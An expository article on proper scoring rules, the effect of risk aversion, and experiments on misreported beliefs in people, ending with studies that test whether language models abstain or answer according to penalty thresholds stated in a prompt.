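# Knowing the optimal report without making it: language models and scoring rules

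## What a scoring rule rewards, and how to tell whether a reporter follows it

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecast based on the stated probability and what then happened. Statisticians use scoring rules to grade forecasts, and experimental economists use them to give people a reason to report what they believe. For any belief and any rule, some report scores highest on average, and it can be found with simple arithmetic.

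Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face the same problem whenever a prompt assigns points to right and wrong answers. They can often solve it as an exercise but choose differently when they have to act on their own uncertainty. The example of tomorrow's weather illustrates most of the terms needed to measure that difference.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a forecaster whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7 reports a number r, which may differ from 0.7. The outcome o is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Her optimal report is the value of r with the highest expected score, given her credence and the scoring rule.

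### Rain at 0.7 under two rules

The quadratic scoring rule deducts the squared distance between the report and the outcome. One common form pays 1 − (r − o)². A report of 0.7 then earns 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it does not. Since the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7, her expected score for an arbitrary report r is

0.7 × [1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.3 × [1 − r²].

The slope of this expression in r is 1.4 − 2r, which is positive below 0.7, zero at 0.7 and negative above it. Her optimal report is therefore her actual credence, 0.7, which scores 0.79 on average. Hedging at 0.5 scores 0.75 whether or not it rains. Reporting 1, or certainty of rain, scores 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.70.

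For any credence p and report r, the expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². The term p(1 − p) is the expected loss from not knowing the outcome, and no report changes it. The term (r − p)² is the expected loss from misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals p. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's actual credence gives the highest expected score. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, reserves "proper" for rules under which the honest report is the only best one, which many writers call "strictly proper". If ties are allowed, a rule that always gives a score of zero is also proper, though it is useless for learning a reporter's credence. Multiplying a proper rule by a positive number or adding a constant leaves it proper, so the same quadratic rule appears in the literature as a penalty, as a score out of 100 and with an extra factor of two.

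Because of the squared term, small errors barely reduce a forecaster's expected earnings. Reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7 lowers them from 0.79 to 0.78, a little over one percent. A small deviation from the optimal report is therefore weak evidence that a reporter has misunderstood anything.

The linear rule, 1 − |r − o|, deducts the distance between report and outcome instead of its square. It rewards exaggeration, even though a report closer to the outcome still scores higher. The score is r if it rains and 1 − r if it does not, so the forecaster expects 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r. This is highest at r = 1, where she expects 0.70, compared with 0.58 for her honest report of 0.7. Neyman gives a similar example with three kinds of weather. A forecaster believes the chance of sun is 70%, cloud 20% and rain 10%, and her score is the probability she gave to the actual weather. She expects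 0.54 if she reports honestly and 0.70 if she reports that sun is certain.

A graph of an honest reporter's expected score against her credence p helps show why squaring the distance should repair the incentive. Under the quadratic rule, the graph is the curve 1 − p + p², which bends upward everywhere. If she reports r, her expected score is the height, at her actual credence, of the straight line that touches the curve at r. At a credence of 0.7, she can expect 0.75 from reporting 0.5, 0.70 from reporting 1, and 0.79 from reporting 0.7. The honest report does best because an upward-bending curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point where they touch. Savage proved in 1971 that every proper rule has an expected-score curve of this shape. Under the linear rule, the best expected score is the larger of p and 1 − p, which forms a V. The best report is 1 for a credence above one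 half and 0 for a credence below it, so a reporter who maximizes her expected score reveals only which side of 0.5 her credence lies on.

The logarithmic rule is a well-known alternative to the quadratic rule. Its score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also proper, but it penalizes overconfidence far more heavily. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome zero probability scores minus infinity.

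### Reporters who dislike risk

All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average score. Risk-averse people will accept a lower average for a smaller spread. Liu and Saona (2026) illustrate this in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* with an analyst who gives a project a 0.75 chance of success and is scored by the quadratic rule, scaled to a maximum of 100. The honest report scores 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 scores 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers it.

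Economists describe such caution with a utility function, a curve that translates money into how much the money matters to its owner and that flattens as the sums grow. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, proved that for a yes-or-no event a risk-averse forecaster with a credence above 0.5 will always report something strictly between 0.5 and her credence, and that greater aversion pulls the report further towards the middle. Suppose the rain forecaster values a payment at its square root. Their condition for the best report then becomes

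p/(1 − p) = r/(1 − r) × √[(1 − (1 − r)²) / (1 − r²)],

and with p = 0.7 its solution is r ≈ 0.65. She accepts a little less if it rains (0.88 in place of 0.91) for a better consolation if it does not (0.57 in place of 0.51).

| Report r | Quadratic rule: expected score | Linear rule: expected score | Quadratic rule: expected square root of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.866 |
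| 0.60 | 0.780 | 0.540 | 0.882 |
| 0.65 | 0.788 | 0.560 | 0.884 |
| 0.70 | 0.790 | 0.580 | 0.882 |
| 0.80 | 0.780 | 0.620 | 0.866 |
| 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

A reporter's utility curve can also make an improper rule proper for that person. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller observe that the linear rule induces honest reports from a forecaster with logarithmic utility, since the logarithm of a linear payment is a logarithmic score. An experimenter who knew the exact curve could adjust the payments to cancel its effect, for instance by paying the square of the quadratic score to someone whose utility is the square root of the payment, but nobody knows the exact curve.

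The standard way around this ignorance is the binarized scoring rule, which rewards the forecaster with a chance of winning a fixed prize. In the version set out in Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), the forecaster reports a probability r of rain. Once the weather is known, the experimenter draws a number k uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If it rained, she wins the prize when (1 − r)² is smaller than k; if it stayed dry, she wins when r² is smaller than k. Her chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − r)² if it rained and 1 − r² if it stayed dry, the same amounts that the quadratic rule would have paid in money. Only two payoffs are possible, the prize and a lesser amount, so the shape of her utility curve between them doesn't affect her choice. However cautious she is, she does best by making the prize as likely as possible, which she does by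 reporting her actual belief, 0.7, and winning 79% of the time.

Hossain and Okui acknowledge two conditions. The forecaster must have no private stake in the event. A farmer who needs rain, for example, may value the prize more in a drought. The forecaster's beliefs must also behave like probabilities, since otherwise the expected loss she is supposed to minimize has no definite value. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that people misreport under this rule even in laboratory settings built to meet those conditions.

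### Answering or abstaining

Few published experiments ask a language model for a probability and score it with a full scoring rule. Most of the direct evidence comes from simpler experiments, in which the prompt contains a factual question and the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance. The model can then answer or abstain.

Suppose the announced scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, deducts L points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. A reporter whose probability of being correct is p expects to score p − (1 − p)L by answering. Answering is therefore better than abstaining exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is called the stated threshold. The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. Someone who is 70% sure of an answer should give it when the penalty is 1, for an expected gain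 of 0.4, but abstain when the penalty is 3, because answering would lose 0.2 points on average. Threshold compliance means answering exactly when one's own probability of being correct exceeds the stated threshold.

Conversely, a threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t) for each error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that designers of mainstream tests state both the threshold and this penalty in the instructions for every question. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) The wording of the prompt affects what a test can show. If the prompt states the threshold, a model can comply by comparing two numbers, without considering the payoffs. If the prompt gives only the penalty, the model has to derive the threshold, so a failure may come from the derivation.

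One might doubt that a choice between answering and abstaining has much to do with scoring rules, which ask for a number. In fact the quadratic penalty is a weighted sum of such choices over every possible threshold. To see this, offer the rain forecaster a bet for each t between 0 and 1 that wins her 1 − t if it rains and loses her t if it does not. This is the answer-or-abstain payoff multiplied through by 1 − t, and she should accept when her credence exceeds t. Now let her hand over a single number r, on the understanding that she accepts every bet with t below r and declines the rest. If it rains, her regrets are the bets she declined, from r up to 1, each of which would have won her 1 − t. Give each bet a weight of 2 and add up:

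∫ from r to 1 of 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − r)².

If it stays dry, her regrets are the bets she accepted, from 0 up to r, each of which cost her t:

∫ from 0 to r of 2t dt = r².

These are the two penalties of the quadratic rule, 0.09 and 0.49 for a report of 0.7.

The same sum shows how much a forecaster should expect to lose by exaggerating. If her credence is 0.7 and she reports 0.9, she commits herself to the bets with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and she expects to lose on every one of them. Their weighted expected losses add up to (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. A small misreport adds little expected loss because the bets with thresholds just above 0.7 are nearly fair.

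Shuford and colleagues studied this result in 1966 and Schervish generalised it in 1989, according to the history in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009). It covers practically every proper rule for yes-or-no events. Proper rules differ only in how much weight they put on each threshold. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally, and the logarithmic rule weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic rule, a decision at a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one at 0.5.

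An abstention experiment with a single penalty therefore tests only part of what a scoring rule tests. The loss at a single threshold is a proper score, but it does not single out the honest report, as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) notes of the equivalent error measure in medical prediction. At a threshold of 0.75, reporters with credences of 0.8 and 0.99 both answer, so inflating 0.8 to 0.99 does not change the score. Misjudgements affect the score only when they move a reporter across the threshold. An experiment with several penalties covers more of the range, and enough of them would in principle recover the whole quadratic score.

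Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, show that a model's quadratic score can be estimated from one yes-or-no observation per question. They draw a random threshold for each question, observe only whether the model's hidden probability lies above it, and compute the weighted loss at that threshold. The average of these losses over many questions is an unbiased estimate of the quadratic score, although the method adds at most one third to the variance of each observation. To put a threshold question to a language model, they use a setting, available with some commercial models, that adds a constant to the model's internal score for a chosen word. For example, adding about −1.1 to the score for "true" makes the model output "true" only if it would have given that option a probability of at least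 0.75. The procedure measures what probability the model assigns without showing it a payoff, so it doesn't test whether the model would act on that probability when a prompt announces a penalty.

### What a truthful report leaves open

If a reporter facing the quadratic rule states 0.7, she may have worked out that 0.7 maximizes her expected score, or she may have ignored the payment formula and said what she thought. A proper rule is designed so that the honest report also maximizes expected payoff, so her report alone doesn't show whether she paid any attention to the rule. A report of 0.6 is no easier to interpret, because an observer cannot tell an optimal report of a credence of 0.6 from a mistaken report of a credence of 0.7. As Healy and Kagel put it in slides on belief elicitation, testing whether a rule elicits true beliefs requires knowing the true beliefs.

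*Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) starts from a standard result in decision theory that choices among bets cannot identify a belief unless one assumes that the value of the prizes does not depend on the event. Under the binarized rule, for example, 0.7 is the best report for someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain who values the prize equally in rain and in sunshine. It is also the best report for someone with a credence of 0.5 who values the prize seven thirds as much in rain as in sunshine. The two would make identical choices among all bets on the weather, so observing more of these choices would not distinguish them.

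Researchers have four ways of making a gap visible in spite of this, and each buys its answer with a different assumption.

Experimenters can supply the credence themselves. If an experimenter draws one ball from an urn and tells the subject that it holds 70 red balls and 30 white ones, both know that the honest report on red is 0.7. Economists call a probability given in this way an induced belief. Under a proper rule, any other report is then suboptimal, at least for a risk-neutral reporter. But a report of 0.7 shows very little, because the subject may have copied the number from the instructions. This is a serious worry for a language model, whose prompt contains the figure.

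Alternatively, the experimenter can use an improper rule, under which the honest report may not maximize the expected score. Under the linear rule, a reporter with a credence of 0.7 maximizes its expected score by reporting 1, and loses 0.12 points in expectation by reporting 0.7. On paper, the cleanest design combines an improper rule with a supplied credence, because the experimenter then knows both the honest report and the score-maximizing one, and the two differ. But this design doesn't show why a reporter chose the honest report. It also replaces the reporter's own uncertainty with a stipulated figure, and for language models the uncertainty of interest is their own.

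Varying the payoffs lets us test a reporter without knowing her credence. If we ask her the same question with penalties of 1, 3 and 9, she should become no more willing to answer as the penalty rises, whatever her probability of being correct. A reporter who answers just as often at 9 as at 1 is either more than 90% sure of every answer she gives or ignoring the penalty, and her error rate will soon show which. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends an audit of this kind, comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. The test assumes that changing the penalty doesn't change the reporter's probability. This is a mild assumption for a person with a settled opinion, but a less safe one for a language model, whose output can shift with any change in the prompt.

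The remaining method is to measure the model's confidence separately and check its choices against it. The measure may be verbal confidence (the probability of being correct that the model states in words or numbers), the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, or the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. A model that puts its chance of being right at 0.8 and then answers under a penalty of 9 has violated the stated threshold, judged by its own stated confidence. Of the four methods, this one comes closest to testing whether a model acts on what it believes, but it is also the most vulnerable to measurement error. A mismatch may mean that the model failed to apply its credence, or that the number it stated was never its credence.

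In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a review of the human experiments, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) draw a related distinction between indirect tests, which examine how people behave within an elicitation procedure, and direct tests, which examine how people respond to its incentives. With a language model, one can also easily pose the payoff problem by itself ("a forecaster believes rain has probability 0.7 and receives 1 − |r − o|; which r is best?") and then put the same model in the forecaster's position with its own question to answer. The comprehension–behaviour gap is the difference between the choice a reporter can identify as optimal and the choice it makes. Both tests are needed to establish a gap, since a reporter that chooses poorly may be unable to do the calculation, and a correct calculation alone does not show what the reporter will choose.

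### What could open a gap

Several quite different failures would produce poor choices under a scoring rule, and they call for different remedies.

The reporter may not understand the rule. If so, it cannot work out that the linear rule favours extreme reports, or that a penalty of 3 requires 75% confidence, even when the problem is posed on its own with every number supplied. This is the easiest explanation to test. Where it holds, the reporter does not understand the rule, so its behaviour does not show a comprehension–behaviour gap.

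A reporter may instead understand the rule but fail to apply it, solving the exercise and then answering the real question as though there were no payoffs. A person might do this from inattention or because the two tasks call on different habits. A model would need to estimate its own chance of being right, compare that with the threshold and only then decide whether to answer, but nothing forces it to do this before it begins writing the answer. If this is the problem, prompting the model to make the comparison explicitly should help.

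A third explanation is that the reporter has a goal other than earning points. Human subjects have many such goals, and Tsakas lists concern for one's self-image, the wish to appear truthful, and what political scientists call cheerleading, in which partisans inflate the chances of their own side. He also proposes detecting them with one additional choice. After eliciting the report, the experimenter offers a choice between two coin tosses involving the prize and some action that would make the event more likely. If the event is a candidate's victory, the action could be a donation to the candidate's campaign. One toss gives either both the prize and the donation or neither, and the other gives exactly one of them. A subject who prefers the first toss has overstated the candidate's chances.

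For language models, the rival goal probably comes from training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that if a test gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the test-taker is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined grade this way. Tuning a model to do well on such tests encourages it to guess. It may keep guessing when a prompt announces a penalty, especially since the penalty is only stated in the prompt and has no real consequence. If so, the model's choices would lean consistently towards answering, whereas arithmetic mistakes could err either way. But a strong habit of answering looks much like a failure to apply the rule, and it will be hard to separate the two with an experiment that changes only the penalty.

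Some reporters may simply follow a norm of honest reporting and give the probability they believe, whatever the payment formula. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller allow for this in human forecasters and call it "excess honesty", meaning reports less distorted than self-interest would predict. Under a proper rule, honest reports also maximize the expected score, so the reports don't reveal whether someone is following the norm. Under the linear rule, a reporter who believes 0.7 and reports it has an expected score of 0.58, while reporting 1 would give 0.70. This looks like a blunder, but it would be wrong to call it a failure of rationality if the reporter can explain that 1 would have scored higher. Developers probably wouldn't want a model to abandon the norm for a few points.

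Finally, the model may have no stable probability to compare with the threshold. If its confidence in an answer moves from 0.6 to 0.9 when someone rephrases the question, or if its probabilities for rain and for no rain don't add up to 1, then its optimal choice is not well defined, for the reason Hossain and Okui attach to their own theorem. The sign of this would be good choices when the experimenter supplies the probability and erratic ones when the model has to find its own. The other explanations all describe a reporter that has a probability but mishandles or withholds it.

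## Experiments on people who misunderstand scoring rules

Much of what economists know about misreporting comes from experiments with induced beliefs. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) used such experiments to test the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. People reported less truthfully when they could see exactly how the rule paid.

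### Two urns and an eight-dollar prize

Undergraduates played ten rounds in a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round the computer chose a red urn or a blue urn, and participants knew the probability that it would choose red, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80%. They first reported the probability that it had chosen red, so an honest participant only had to repeat the number on the screen. They made two more reports after the computer drew balls from the chosen urn. Each report determined the participant's chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and their chance if it was blue.

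| Report on red | Chance of $8 if the urn is red | Chance of $8 if the urn is blue | Overall chance if red is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last column peaks at the honest report, as it should under a proper rule. But a participant who looks only at the middle columns may be tempted to lower a report from 0.8 to 0.7, which loses five points if the urn is red and gains fifteen if it is blue.

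Danz and colleagues kept the prize and the scoring rule the same and varied what participants knew. Every participant was told that the most accurate guess would give the largest chance of winning. The full-information group also read a description of the procedure, saw the two chances of winning for any position of the slider, and learned at the end of each round what chance each guess had earned. A second group had all of this plus a calculator, which took a belief and showed the overall chance of winning for every possible report. A third group was told nothing more about the payment except that the prize was $8. Each group had about 60 people.

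With full information, 41.5% of first guesses differed from the probability on the screen. The rate was 52.8% when that probability was not 50%, and 40.6% if errors of up to five points are also allowed. The average false report was off by almost 17 points. Only 15% of participants repeated the given probability in all ten rounds, although 70% agreed afterwards that they had always reported their most accurate guess.

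| What participants knew | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the given probability was not 50% | Of which towards 50% | Of which towards the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full information and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| The same, with a verbal description of the procedure | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
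| The same, with feedback after each round: rounds 1–2 | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| The same, with feedback after each round: rounds 9–10 | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

The last two columns give shares of all reports at those probabilities, and the small remainder fell on the wrong side of 50%. Among participants with full information, false reports tended towards the middle (p = 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Participants who knew only that accuracy pays best misreported less than half as often when the given probability was not 50%, and their false reports showed no such tendency. Confusion about the urns or sliders is unlikely to explain the difference, because these were the same for both groups.

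A further group was given no payoff numbers at the start and learned them gradually from the feedback after each round. Its false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues read this as a growing bias towards the middle, but their breakdown by direction shows that, by the end, 27.5% of this group's reports away from 50% had moved towards the nearer extreme and only 8.7% towards the middle. A possible reason is that the feedback shows only the chance earned with the urn that came up, which is usually the likelier one, and this makes more extreme reports look better. These results confirm that information about the payoffs increases misreporting, but not that it moves reports towards the middle.

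The later guesses, which required participants to update on the balls they had seen, are harder to grade. When the correct answer was not 0 or 1, only 6.9% of these guesses matched it. Information seems to have had a similar but smaller effect here. When the correct answer was moderately far from 50%, participants with full information answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those without the numbers.

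### Behavioural incentive compatibility

A mechanism is incentive compatible if telling the truth is a participant's best strategy. Economists normally prove this for a participant who satisfies certain assumptions. Danz and colleagues propose that it should also hold for real participants, and they offer two tests, which they regard as weak. Information about the incentives should make reports more truthful, and most people who choose directly among the payoffs should pick the option that is best in theory. They call a mechanism behaviourally incentive compatible if it passes. In the urn experiment, the binarized rule failed the first test.

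For the second, they did not mention beliefs. At the end of an unrelated study, 162 participants saw a menu of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, with the same chances of winning as in the table of reports above. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue one, and participants knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% in one decision and 30% in the other. The best pair at 20% is the one an honest report of 0.2 would earn, with a 36% chance of winning on the red ticket and 96% on the blue.

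Most participants did not choose the best pair. At a probability of 20%, 50.6% of them chose a pair closer to the middle of the menu and 19.8% chose one closer to the nearer extreme, so at most 30% can have chosen the best pair. At 30%, the shares were 38.3% and 18.5%, which leaves at most 43%. Unlike those in the urn experiment, these participants had no hint about which choice was right, so some of them may have been unable to work it out. But because they chose from a menu and did not have to state a probability, the result does rule out one defence of the scoring rule, that people misreport only because they find it odd to state a probability.

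The quadratic rule, paid in money, did no better on the first test. Danz and colleagues ran it online with 60 participants in each version. At probabilities other than 50%, 39.2% of reports were false when participants had information about the payoffs, compared with 25.6% when they did not.

They also tested whether the distortion matters for beliefs that people form themselves. They repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which students add two-digit numbers and can choose to be paid by tournament. Participants then reported their chances of having ranked first in a group of four. When participants were given no numbers about the binarized rule, women reported chances 15 points lower than men with the same performance, in line with the original study. With the numbers, the gap was 4 points and could not be distinguished from zero, and the reports no longer helped to explain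 why more men entered the tournament. This evidence is suggestive but much weaker than the evidence from the urns, because the two versions had only 142 students in total and the two estimated gaps are only about 1.4 standard errors apart.

### Evidence in the rule's favour

Hossain and Okui tested their binarized rule against the quadratic rule in an experiment published in 2013. Participants knew the objective probability of an event and reported it once under each rule. Reports were more accurate under the binarized rule overall and among risk-averse participants, but the rules did not differ significantly for the other participants. Participants read the instructions for both rules before starting, so they may have guessed what the experiment compared. Hossain and Okui also excluded some of the least accurate reports from their analysis.

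Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, removed both weaknesses. They assigned 120 people in Melbourne to start with one rule or the other, based the main comparison on that first part and dropped no observations. Participants saw an urn with 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 red balls out of 100 and reported the chance of drawing a red one. They could try out reports on a calculator for a minute. When the true chance was not 50%, the average error was 10 points under the binarized rule and 13 under the quadratic rule. Nearly all of the difference came from risk-averse participants, as the theory of risk aversion predicts. Their errors averaged 9 points under the binarized rule and 15 under the quadratic rule.

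The replication compares two rules, while Danz and colleagues compared different descriptions of one rule. The binarized rule can therefore do better than the quadratic rule and still fail to elicit honest reports, and the averages in the replication suggest that it does. At the four probabilities other than 50%, honest reports would have been an average of 32.5 percentage points from 50%. Reports averaged 24 points from 50% under the binarized rule and 22 under the quadratic rule. Yet fewer than 5% of the participants said they had not clearly understood how their guesses determined their pay.

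An attempt to replicate the Pittsburgh result directly has so far recruited too few people to confirm or refute it. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered an experiment from the Technical University Bergakademie Freiberg in which participants would make five predictions about the UK National Lottery, whose odds are objective, and then choose from two menus of lotteries. Half would see detailed information about the binarized rule. He hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference in October 2025 but recruited eight. The registry entry, last updated in November 2025, lists no paper or public data.

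### Asking online, with and without incentives

Online participants usually have less time than laboratory students to read the instructions for a complicated payment rule, and less help understanding them. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, recruited 470 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into three groups. One group received a flat fee whatever they reported, another faced the binarized rule described in words, and the third faced the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. In this mechanism, the participant reports a belief of B% that a statement is true, and the computer draws a number W between 0 and 100. When W is no greater than B, she wins a bonus if the statement is true. When W is greater, she gets a lottery with a W% chance of the same bonus. An honest report gives her whichever option has the better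 odds.

Under both incentive schemes, participants were told that accurate reports maximize their chance of a bonus. Burdea and Woon left out detailed payoff numbers because an earlier version of the Pittsburgh study had shown that such numbers distort reports.

They measured comprehension with four questions about the payment scheme. Participants got 73% of them right on the first attempt under the binarized rule, 72% under the flat fee and 47% under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. The questions had to differ between schemes, so the ranking may partly reflect how hard each quiz was. But participants also rated the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism the hardest to understand, followed by the binarized rule and then the flat fee.

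These differences had little effect on the accuracy of the reports. For events with a known probability, such as the roll of a die, participants reported exactly the correct probability 61.6% of the time under the binarized rule, 59.5% under the flat fee and 53.6% under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. Average errors were between 11 and 13 points, and none of the differences was significant. The two incentive schemes helped only participants without a college degree.

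It is harder to say whether the people who understood a scheme best also reported most truthfully, because the main analysis relates accuracy to attention, education and numeracy but leaves out the quiz on the payment scheme. Numeracy mattered most by far, with less numerate participants an estimated 43 points behind in exact accuracy. However, the numeracy test consisted of six questions about the probabilities of events such as dice rolls and coin flips, and three of these had direct counterparts among the events whose probabilities participants later reported. Someone who can't work out the chance of rolling an even number will do badly on both tasks, however well she understands the payment rule. The correlation therefore shows that knowing a probability helps people report it, but not that understanding the incentives does.

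That overlap also allows a comparison between an exercise and a paid report. Participants were about 12 percentage points less likely to give the right number in the belief task than in the matching hypothetical questions, both under the binarized rule and under the flat fee, and 16 points less likely under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. Because the drop was just as large under the flat fee, which did not reward accuracy, misunderstanding of the binarized rule is unlikely to have caused it. Tiredness is a simpler possible explanation, and Burdea and Woon caution against blaming the incentives.

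The binarized rule did better when the screen didn't show participants the answer. When participants reported their confidence in true-or-false statements about history and politics, they reported exactly 50% about 8 percentage points less often under the binarized rule than under the flat fee, and their reports were more often on the correct side of 50%. Burdea and Woon suggest that people must work to find out what they believe, and that a bonus they can understand makes the work worthwhile. The result runs against a pull toward 50%, but it fits the Pittsburgh finding that describing the rule without numbers does little harm.

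The same researchers, with a co-author, have since reached a more negative conclusion. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the same two mechanisms with simply asking for the probability. Both mechanisms took more time and effort. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than simply asking, and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism also reduced accuracy, though by less.

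Better reasoning about probability reduced errors under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism but not under the binarized rule. According to 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, participants who found the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism difficult often put in more effort and became more accurate, but those who found the binarized rule difficult did not. If misreporting under the binarized rule were mainly a failure of calculation, people who reason better about probability should have misreported less.

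### What deriving the optimal report would fix

Danz and colleagues roughly divide the misreports in their full-information group, at probabilities other than 50%, into three shares. About 38% still occur when participants have no numbers about the payoffs, so the researchers attribute these to the task itself, for example to people who didn't understand what to report. Another 25% disappear when participants have the calculator. The remaining 37% are related to the incentives but persist with the calculator. The split between the last two shares is uncertain because the calculator's effect falls just short of significance (p = 0.056).

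Being able to derive the optimal report would remove confusion about the payoffs. Under the binarized rule, a participant has to weight two chances of winning by the probabilities of the two urns, and someone who can't do this may use a rule of thumb instead. One participant in Pittsburgh kept reporting 50%, reasoning that a 75% chance of the prize was "my best chance of making the most money". Doing the calculation would have shown that when the probability of red is 80%, the honest report gives an 84% chance.

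The calculator did that sum for people, and they still misreported 39.8% of the time when the given probability was not 50%. The rate would probably be lower if everyone could work out the optimal report, since people had to use the calculator and believe it. Among people who had the calculator, those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking misreported less, but scores did not predict misreporting in the groups given full information without the calculator or given no numbers.

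Teaching a cautious person to derive the optimum under the quadratic rule would only make her shade her report towards the middle more precisely. Danz and colleagues found that participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported under either the binarized or the quadratic rule, whereas the Melbourne experiment found a clear effect under the quadratic rule. The two experiments measured risk attitudes differently and ran in different settings, and neither shows how much of the bias under the quadratic rule comes from caution.

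Some people may want similar chances of winning whichever urn comes up, even if that lowers their overall chance. Economists call this hedging, and it falls outside the standard theory that the binarized rule relies on. The "safe" option in the table is a 75% chance of $8 and a 25% chance of nothing, so it is the same kind of gamble as the honest report, with worse odds. Hedging can still look like risk aversion, which is how one participant explained a habit of reporting 50%. A participant who changes her mind after comparing the odds was confused, while one who doesn't has a preference for hedging that calculation won't remove.

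Reporting a probability too close to the middle costs participants very little. When red is 80% likely, reporting 0.7 lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents on an $8 prize. Each guess had a one-in-fifteen chance of counting for payment, so the expected cost was about half a cent. This small loss explains why the rule fails to correct people who have some other reason to deviate. It can't by itself explain the pull towards the middle, because participants without the numbers faced the same loss and were more truthful. Being able to derive the optimal report would not help, since the same calculation shows how little a participant loses by missing it.

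Danz and colleagues therefore suggest asking for less precise beliefs so that the incentives can be stronger. An experimenter who only needs to know whether someone's credence exceeds 30% can ask just that. Similarly, Schlag and Tremewan (2020), in *Simple Belief Elicitation*, use a method that gives bounds on a belief instead of a single number. Their participants found it easier to understand than a popular, more exact alternative.

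## Experiments that pose the payoff problem alone and inside a real question

Danz and colleagues gave people a calculator that showed the chance of winning for every possible report, and many still misreported. Two studies ran a comparable test on language models, first posing the payoff problem alone and then attaching the same payoffs to a real question. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models from 2024, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested small open-weight models. Both studies offered a choice between answering and abstaining instead of using a full scoring rule.

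### What models can work out from the payoffs alone

There appears to be no published experiment in which a model receives a named scoring rule and a credence and has to derive the best report. A current model would very probably manage it, because the algebra is short. Researchers have mostly used scoring rules with models for other purposes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used five proper rules as rewards for training models to forecast news events, and the resulting forecasters differed from rule to rule. Training with a reward adjusts a model's parameters after it has made its forecasts, so the model can improve without working out which report the rule favours.

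Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of comprehension in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the probability of an event and a table of losses, so it only had to choose the best action. With a medium amount of reasoning, the model reliably chose the action the probability implied. With reasoning switched off, it did so in 87.0% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the condition. Each problem amounts to comparing a probability with a threshold. The quadratic rule is a sum of such comparisons, so a model that gets them all right is close to being able to find the optimal report.

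In their main benchmark, Sun and colleagues withheld the probability and gave the model a table of past cases from which to infer it. When the cases had no distinguishing features, or only one, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning chose optimally at all nine thresholds. Without reasoning, it fell well short of the optimal payoff even on these easy problems, because its choices did not fit the probabilities it had reported in a separate prompt. Because the uncertainty came from data in the prompt, the benchmark doesn't show whether a model applies payoffs to doubts about its own answers.

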